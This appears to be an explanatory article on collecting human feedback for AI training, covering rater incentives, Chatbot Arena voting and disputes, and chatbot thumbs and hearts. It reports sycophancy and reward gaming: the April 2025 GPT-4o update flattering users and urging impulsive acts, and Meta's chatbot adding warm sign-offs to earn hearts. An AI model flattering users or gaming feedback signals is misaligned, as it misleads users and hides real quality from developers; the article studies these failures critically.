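Suppose an employer pays $1.25 per comparison. A rater who spends five minutes judging each one carefully earns $15 an hour, which was the median wage in the data workers' survey. A rater who guesses, taking one minute each, earns $75 an hour.

Now suppose the employer cuts the rate to 50 cents a comparison, or $60 for the batch, and hides 20 comparisons with known answers among the 120. Anyone who gets at least 16 of the 20 right earns a $100 bonus. Careful judgments of these comparisons are right 95% of the time. The table shows the rater's average pay minus the $12 an hour the rater could have earned elsewhere.

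| Share judged carefully | Hours | Left with pay per task | Chance of bonus | Left with bonus scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | $126 | 0.6% | $37 |
| Half | 6 | $78 | 32% | $20 |
| 80% | 8.4 | $49 | 86% | $45 |
| All | 10 | $30 | 99.7% | $40 |

With pay per task, every careful judgment costs the rater money. The bonus makes careful work pay slightly better than guessing, but the best-paying choice in the table is to be careful on 80% of the items and guess on the rest. Raising the pass mark to 18 would remove the advantage of that mix over careful work on every item. But a fully careful rater would then miss the bonus about one time in 13, and guessing would again pay slightly better than careful work, so the employer would need to raise the bonus too.

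The scheme also fails if raters can always start another batch. In ten hours a guesser could finish five batches and collect $300 in basic pay, while the careful rater earns about $160. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the number of tasks in their model. A real employer would have to limit the work or remove people who keep failing.

The researchers also compare a single bonus with pay that rises with every check a rater passes. They measure how much worse off each scheme leaves the employer than if it could see raters' effort. At the rates they prove for large numbers of checks, going from 25 checks to 100 shrinks that shortfall to about 42% of its former size with a single bonus and to 25% with gradual pay. Raters can aim just above a single pass mark, and more checks let them aim more precisely, but under gradual pay each extra mistake lowers their earnings.

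### Hidden questions with known answers

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that a hidden check question needs an answer almost everyone would accept and should look like the rest of the work. Raters who recognise the question can answer it carefully and put less effort into the others.

They tested this with 90 people on Prolific, who each chose which answer was safer in nine pairs. Two of the pairs decided whether the person earned a bonus worth half the basic payment. These two pairs looked normal for 45 people, while for the other 45 the text announced an attention check and stated which answer to select.

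| Accuracy on the other seven pairs | Passed both checks | Failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Normal-looking checks | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Announced checks | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The normal-looking checks separated better raters from worse ones by 11.1 points, compared with 7 for the announced checks. With only 45 people per group, this is weak evidence that the normal-looking checks work better. The experiment doesn't show whether the bonus made people more careful, because everyone could earn one. It also doesn't show how well the checks predict work on close pairs, because the other seven pairs had fairly clear answers too.

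The researchers found suitable questions by choosing pairs on which a reward model was most certain, and they suggest that experts then review the selection. That review is important because a reward model is trained on earlier raters' judgments. If those raters favoured long answers, new raters may earn their bonus by favouring them too.

### What each check catches

Each kind of bad rating leaves different traces, so a check that exposes one can miss another.

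| What the rater does | Known answers | Repeated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | Gets about half wrong | Contradicts about half |
| Always picks the worse answer | Gets nearly all wrong | Looks consistent |
| Copies an AI's choices | Usually passes | Usually passes |
| Judges carefully but has unusual tastes | May fail if the question is a matter of taste | Usually passes |

Neither check reliably catches AI use, which may be why OpenAI's contractor projects rely on human reviewers. But reviewers can look for signs of AI only where a contractor has written something, so they have nothing to examine when the contractor just picks A or B.

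Speed is also a doubtful sign of AI use. Xu and Malkin expected AI users to finish their survey sooner, but suspected users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

Reviewers can also accuse honest people. Two researchers read the survey answers and judged whether AI had written them. They cleared 11 of the 46 people the software had flagged, and suspected six of the 153 it hadn't. If the software was right about everyone, the researchers caught 76% of AI users and wrongly suspected 4% of everyone else. At those rates, reviewers checking 1,000 contractors, 8% of whom used AI, would catch 61 users and wrongly suspect 36 other people. If only 2% used AI, they would catch 15 and wrongly suspect 38, so most of the people they suspected would be innocent.

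The six additional suspects were mostly on Prolific, where far fewer people seemed to use AI. Flagged answers were more polished and detailed than the rest, so a person who writes that way without help may attract suspicion. Contractors who fear being accused have a reason to write shorter, rougher comments, which would leave out detail the developer could use.

Contractors may also learn to give the judgment a reviewer expects. One former Outlier worker with business expertise said a reviewer without that expertise had marked down their work. Even when an appeal was accurate, managers often preferred to tell people to raise their average with more good work. If pay or future work depends on those marks, an expert may start agreeing with a mistaken reviewer, which would raise agreement while making the ratings worse. Having two reviewers judge some of the work separately, with no effect on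 the contractor's pay, would show how much the marks depend on the reviewer.

Keeping the reasons for a suspicion private helps stop contractors from learning to evade the check, but an innocent contractor can't answer evidence they haven't seen. In the data workers' survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. Outlier suspended one worker for three months before a manager restored the account. The worker concluded that an automated system had flagged it without good reason.

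Before dismissing a contractor for using AI, an employer could have a second reviewer examine the evidence and hear the contractor's explanation. It could also test its reviewers by mixing in comments that people wrote under supervision. The share of those comments that reviewers attribute to AI would be an estimate of how often they accuse honest contractors.

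## Unpaid users: Arena votes and ChatGPT thumbs

Contractors judge answers to other people's questions, whereas people who use a chatbot for their own purposes know what they wanted from it. Some of these users give feedback without pay, but a developer can't train them, set them test questions or tell them to take more time. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compare two anonymous answers, while ChatGPT users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a single reply.

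### A blind vote on one's own question

The research organisation LMSYS opened Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) in April 2023. In the procedure that *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes, a visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for one of the models, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. About 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes by January 2024, and Arena now reports more than five million monthly users.

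Hiding the names keeps a company's reputation from influencing votes, as long as the answers don't reveal the model. The site discards conversations that mention a model or company by name. Since July 2025 it has also used a language model to find prompts such as "What is your name?", which account for less than 4% of votes according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. A regular visitor might still recognise a model by its style.

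When people choose their own prompts, they judge answers to questions they wanted answered, and developers can't prepare for a fixed list. Chiang and colleagues sorted the prompts into 600 topics, and the largest held only 1% of them. But the prompts also depend on who visits the site, and the team expected visitors to be mostly hobbyists and AI researchers. People also often ask a question because they don't know the answer, which makes factual errors hard for them to notice.

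To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge some of the same pairs, spending three to five minutes on each and looking up facts. The students agreed with the original voters 73–83% of the time and with each other 79–90%. The researchers attribute most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

These figures make individual votes look more reliable than they are, because every pair included GPT-4-Turbo, which was much stronger than its two opponents. Voters preferred it 76–81% of the time and the students 83–89%, so they would often have agreed by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is roughly −0.07 to 0.42 between voters and students if ties are ignored. The check supports the ranking, since both groups put the same model first, but it is weak evidence that any single vote is right.

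### From votes to a ranking

Arena uses the Bradley-Terry formula to give each model a single score, and ranks models by that score. On the scale used in chess, a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time, so the site can rank models that have rarely been compared directly. Arena shows some pairs more often than others, and gives votes on common pairs less weight to compensate.

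Nobody pays the voters or checks their work, so the site has to detect careless voters from their votes. Chiang and colleagues proposed comparing each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. In a small test, the stricter version of this method caught 13 of 25 people who had typed repetitive or meaningless prompts, and wrongly flagged 1 of 25 normal users. In September 2025, Arena added a filter for unusual voting patterns.

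Developers can use Arena's data for training as well as for ranking. Chiang and colleagues planned to release more than 100,000 votes, each with its conversation, which is the form of data developers need to train a reward model. Arena also shares conversations with companies that test unreleased models on the site, to help them improve those models.

### Length, formatting and tone

Voters tend to prefer long, neatly formatted answers. To separate this preference from the rest of a model's score, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced "style control", which adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

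P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB + γ × z)))

Here rA and rB are the two models' scores, z is the difference in style between the answers, and γ is the weight that best fits the votes. For length, the calculation of z starts from

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

This makes answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or parts of words) almost equal, at −0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens are far apart, at −0.33. The software then rescales the result so that different features can be compared.

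The fitted weight was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally good models, a one-unit advantage in length therefore raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, probably because answers with lists tend to be longer.

The adjustment moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. It may also be unfair to some models, because a long answer can win by explaining each step of a solution, and the formula will then treat part of that real advantage as style. LMSYS acknowledges this and says that settling it would require randomised trials of length and formatting.

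Arena later extended the method to emojis and tone, using an AI model to classify the tone of each conversation. Models with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative ones beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

Style control changes the ranking but not the votes, so a developer who trains a reward model on the raw votes can still teach it to favour long, cheerful answers. *From Lists to Emojis*, a study of such biases, found that less than 1% biased data was enough to introduce a significant bias.

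### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

A high Arena ranking brings a company publicity, which gives it a reason to build models that please voters. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and announced that it would add the public version (quoted in Willison, 2025). The experimental version was one of the models that dropped in the rankings when Arena adjusted for tone and emojis.

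The same month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) used data on two million votes and 243 models to argue that Arena's rules favoured large companies. Companies could test models privately and withhold the results, and Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, and found that Arena had removed 205 models while officially listing only 47 as retired.

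A company that tests several variants privately and publishes only the highest score can get a better score by luck. For example, if it submits 27 equally good variants and chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 6 points, the highest score will be about 12 points too high on average.

Arena replied that this effect is small and temporary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, enough to raise the chance of beating an equal opponent from 50% to less than 52%. It also said the gain disappears as new votes come in. The much larger gains in the paper's simulation depended on how widely its researchers assumed the scores would vary.

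Arena's argument is sound where the variants are equally good. If they differ, a company can pick the one voters actually prefer, and new votes will confirm its high score. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. Whether it does depends on whether votes measure usefulness, since a variant that wins by being longer and more flattering will keep winning after release without being more useful.

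The two sides also disagreed about how much training on Arena data helps. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that this test uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so it doesn't measure success with human voters. The experiment still shows that Arena data can prepare a model for the kind of question Arena's users ask.

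Another dispute was mostly about definitions. Arena objected to a figure of under 9% for the share of open models and gave its own as 40.9%. But the paper counted fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from those with only their trained weights published (29.7%), for a total of 38.6%.

Both sides had something at stake. The paper discloses that several of its researchers worked at Cohere, which enters models on Arena. LMArena raised $100 million in 2025 and planned to offer feedback services to the companies whose models it ranks.

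### Arena's rules in late 2026

The table compares Singh and colleagues' five recommendations with *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena's policy as of late October 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena gives private results only to the company, which can withdraw a model during testing |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | No fixed number; companies may test several if Arena has capacity |
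| Remove equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such rule |
| Show models in a way that reduces uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have an equal chance, with adjustments |
| List all removed models | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena has tightened other rules. When a company releases a model that it had tested anonymously, Arena marks the score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. LMArena's earlier policy applied a similar label only if the company had tested more than ten variants at once, but it specified 2,000 new votes, while the current policy gives no number. A company that puts a model on the leaderboard shortly before releasing it publicly must also confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical, which addresses the problem with Llama 4.

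### The flattering GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that training combines several rewards, including ones for correctness, safety and helpfulness. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

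An added reward can have this effect without being large. Suppose the main reward is 0.8 for a balanced reply and 0.6 for a flattering one, while the reward from thumbs is 0.5 for the balanced reply and 0.9 for the flattering one. If only the main reward counts, training favours the balanced reply. If thumbs make up 40% of the total, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.72 against 0.68.

OpenAI missed the problem in its tests before release. Its offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, looked good, but none of them measured flattery. In an A/B test, which compares the behaviour of users who get the new version with that of other users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI released the model because users responded positively, and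 later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor safeguard because OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up will tend to do well on such a test even if its answers have become worse. Bansal and colleagues found a similar problem when the same feedback format was used for both training and testing.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat faults in a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, and add a trial phase for users who want to give early feedback. Its contractors now mark down flattery.

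Neither account shows how much the thumbs ratings contributed. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and newer data, and OpenAI published no test of a version without the thumbs reward.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a cleaner test at Meta. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's replies would receive a heart from the user. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight this reward received, and randomly assigned users to them.

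| Weight of the heart reward | Change in hearts from users | Helpfulness and safety scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | Slightly lower |
| 0.3 | +28% | Lower, with a larger fall in helpfulness |

The weights for helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 in every version. The paper's introduction says that hearts increased while the model maintained helpfulness and safety, but both scores fell in its results. The chatbot's tone also became more "bubbly", and with too much weight on hearts it added endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

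That ending scored well because users often gave a heart to close a conversation on a warm note, and the reward model had learned to expect hearts after goodbyes. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average prediction still had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts, which made it useful for increasing hearts, whether or not the answers improved.

### Who clicks, and on what

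Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart. If that rate applied in the experiment, a 28% increase would mean about 13 hearts per 10,000 messages instead of 10. Han and colleagues labelled every message without a heart as a negative example, although most users who gave no heart had probably never considered giving one. Hearts were also more common in certain kinds of conversation, such as personal writing and emotional bonding with the AI.

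Thumbs have a similar problem because the people who click may differ from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 people see a flattering reply and another 1,000 see a plain one.

| | Flattering reply | Plain reply |
|---|---|---|
| People who like it | 400 | 700 |
| Thumbs-up | 20 (5% of them) | 14 (2% of them) |
| People who dislike it | 600 | 300 |
| Thumbs-down | 6 (1% of them) | 9 (3% of them) |
| Share of clicks that are positive | 77% | 61% |

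In this invented example, most people prefer the plain reply, but the flattering one gets the better rating because people who like it click more often. Collecting more clicks wouldn't remove this bias, but the developer could estimate it by asking a random sample of users, including those who never click, for their opinion.

A click also doesn't show what the user was judging. A thumbs-down may refer to a factual error, the tone, a slow response or a refusal. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes penalised correct refusals, because users rarely give a heart to a refusal. They tried to filter out such cases, with little success, and relied on the separate safety reward instead.

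### Approval and benefit

A user who reads carefully and rates honestly can still approve of a harmful answer, because a thumbs-up or thumbs-down records their reaction at that moment. Someone who asks whether to quit a job may enjoy being told that the plan is brilliant, but can't yet know how it will turn out.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs ratings from users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Conversations that could distort a person's beliefs about reality, value judgments or actions were more likely to get a thumbs-up than conversations in general. Where the distortion appeared to have happened, ratings were still above average if people had adopted distorted beliefs, but well below average if it had affected their values or actions.

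One possible reason is that people notice a bad decision sooner than a false belief. The comparison shows that a developer can't rely on thumbs ratings to detect this kind of harm. It doesn't prove that the distortion caused the ratings, because people in such conversations may have different reasons for clicking than other users do.

OpenAI responded by giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is hard to measure. Han and colleagues found that a ten-point rise in the share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds that people were still using the chatbot in their second week. But people who already like a chatbot are more likely both to give hearts and to return, and returning doesn't prove that the chatbot helps them. The researchers also warn that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict from a single reply.

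### What users write next

Users give much more detailed feedback when they continue the conversation, for example by writing that the code doesn't run or that the answer missed the question. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested how useful such comments are. The researchers inserted an error into each of 2,000 answers. In one, they deleted a condition from a database command so that it erased every account instead of only the inactive ones. Two AI models then tried to improve the answers, with or without simulated feedback. A smaller test varied the amount of detail in the feedback.

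| Feedback | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B, a smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| "Something is wrong" | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The feedback in the second row is similar to a thumbs-down, and it gave about a third of the benefit of full feedback. The researchers also tried 1,000 real user comments, which raised the share of problems resolved from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen.

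AI judges often failed to recognise the improvement. From the real conversations, the researchers selected cases in which only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred that revision in 34% of Gemini 3 Flash's cases and 54% of Qwen's. In the rest, it chose the other answer or called a tie. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the judge favoured changes in style, and that models were worse at judging problems they couldn't fix alone. A developer who replaced users with an AI judge could therefore lose information that the AI lacks.

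The results for real comments are less certain than those for inserted errors. Another AI judged whether each problem had been solved, and it agreed closely with a human check on inserted errors (kappa 0.81) but poorly on real comments (0.24). The study also used the feedback to revise individual answers, not to train a model. Training would require selecting comments carefully because, according to the filter, only 48% of the real ones applied to everyone who might ask the same question. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is stating a personal need, not pointing out an error in the first recipe.

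Arena now uses people's behaviour too. Its ranking of AI agents, launched in June 2026, counts signals such as file downloads, retries and disapproval. One signal initially measured how often a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. This gave no credit to models that needed fewer corrections, so in September Arena changed the score to count every turn it could judge.

### Comparing the two designs

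| | Arena vote | ChatGPT thumb |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding | The site hides the models' names until the vote | The user knows the product |
| Selection | People who choose to visit and vote | The users who choose to click |
| Context | Usually a short exchange with unfamiliar models | The user's own work, sometimes with memory of earlier conversations |
| Incentive to manipulate | Companies gain publicity from a high rank | Training can raise the number of clicks without improving the answers |

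Hiding the models' names protects votes from brand loyalty but not from flattery. Users who see two answers side by side may notice excessive praise more easily when the other answer is plainer. But very positive answers have an advantage on Arena, which suggests that this protection is limited.

Arena has tried to add the context its votes lack. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of single-model chats into comparisons between two models partway through the conversation. These users asked longer and harder questions, but Arena found two new biases in their votes. They favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, perhaps because the new answer sounded familiar. Arena now corrects for both with extra terms in the formula, as it does for style.

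Arena and chatbot feedback need different safeguards because the incentives differ. Arena can limit what companies gain from private tests by publishing every result, as Singh and colleagues proposed. A chatbot's developer controls both the training and the test, so it needs at least one measure of quality that it doesn't reward in training. It could ask a random sample of users whether the advice they got a week earlier had worked, and keep their answers out of the training data.
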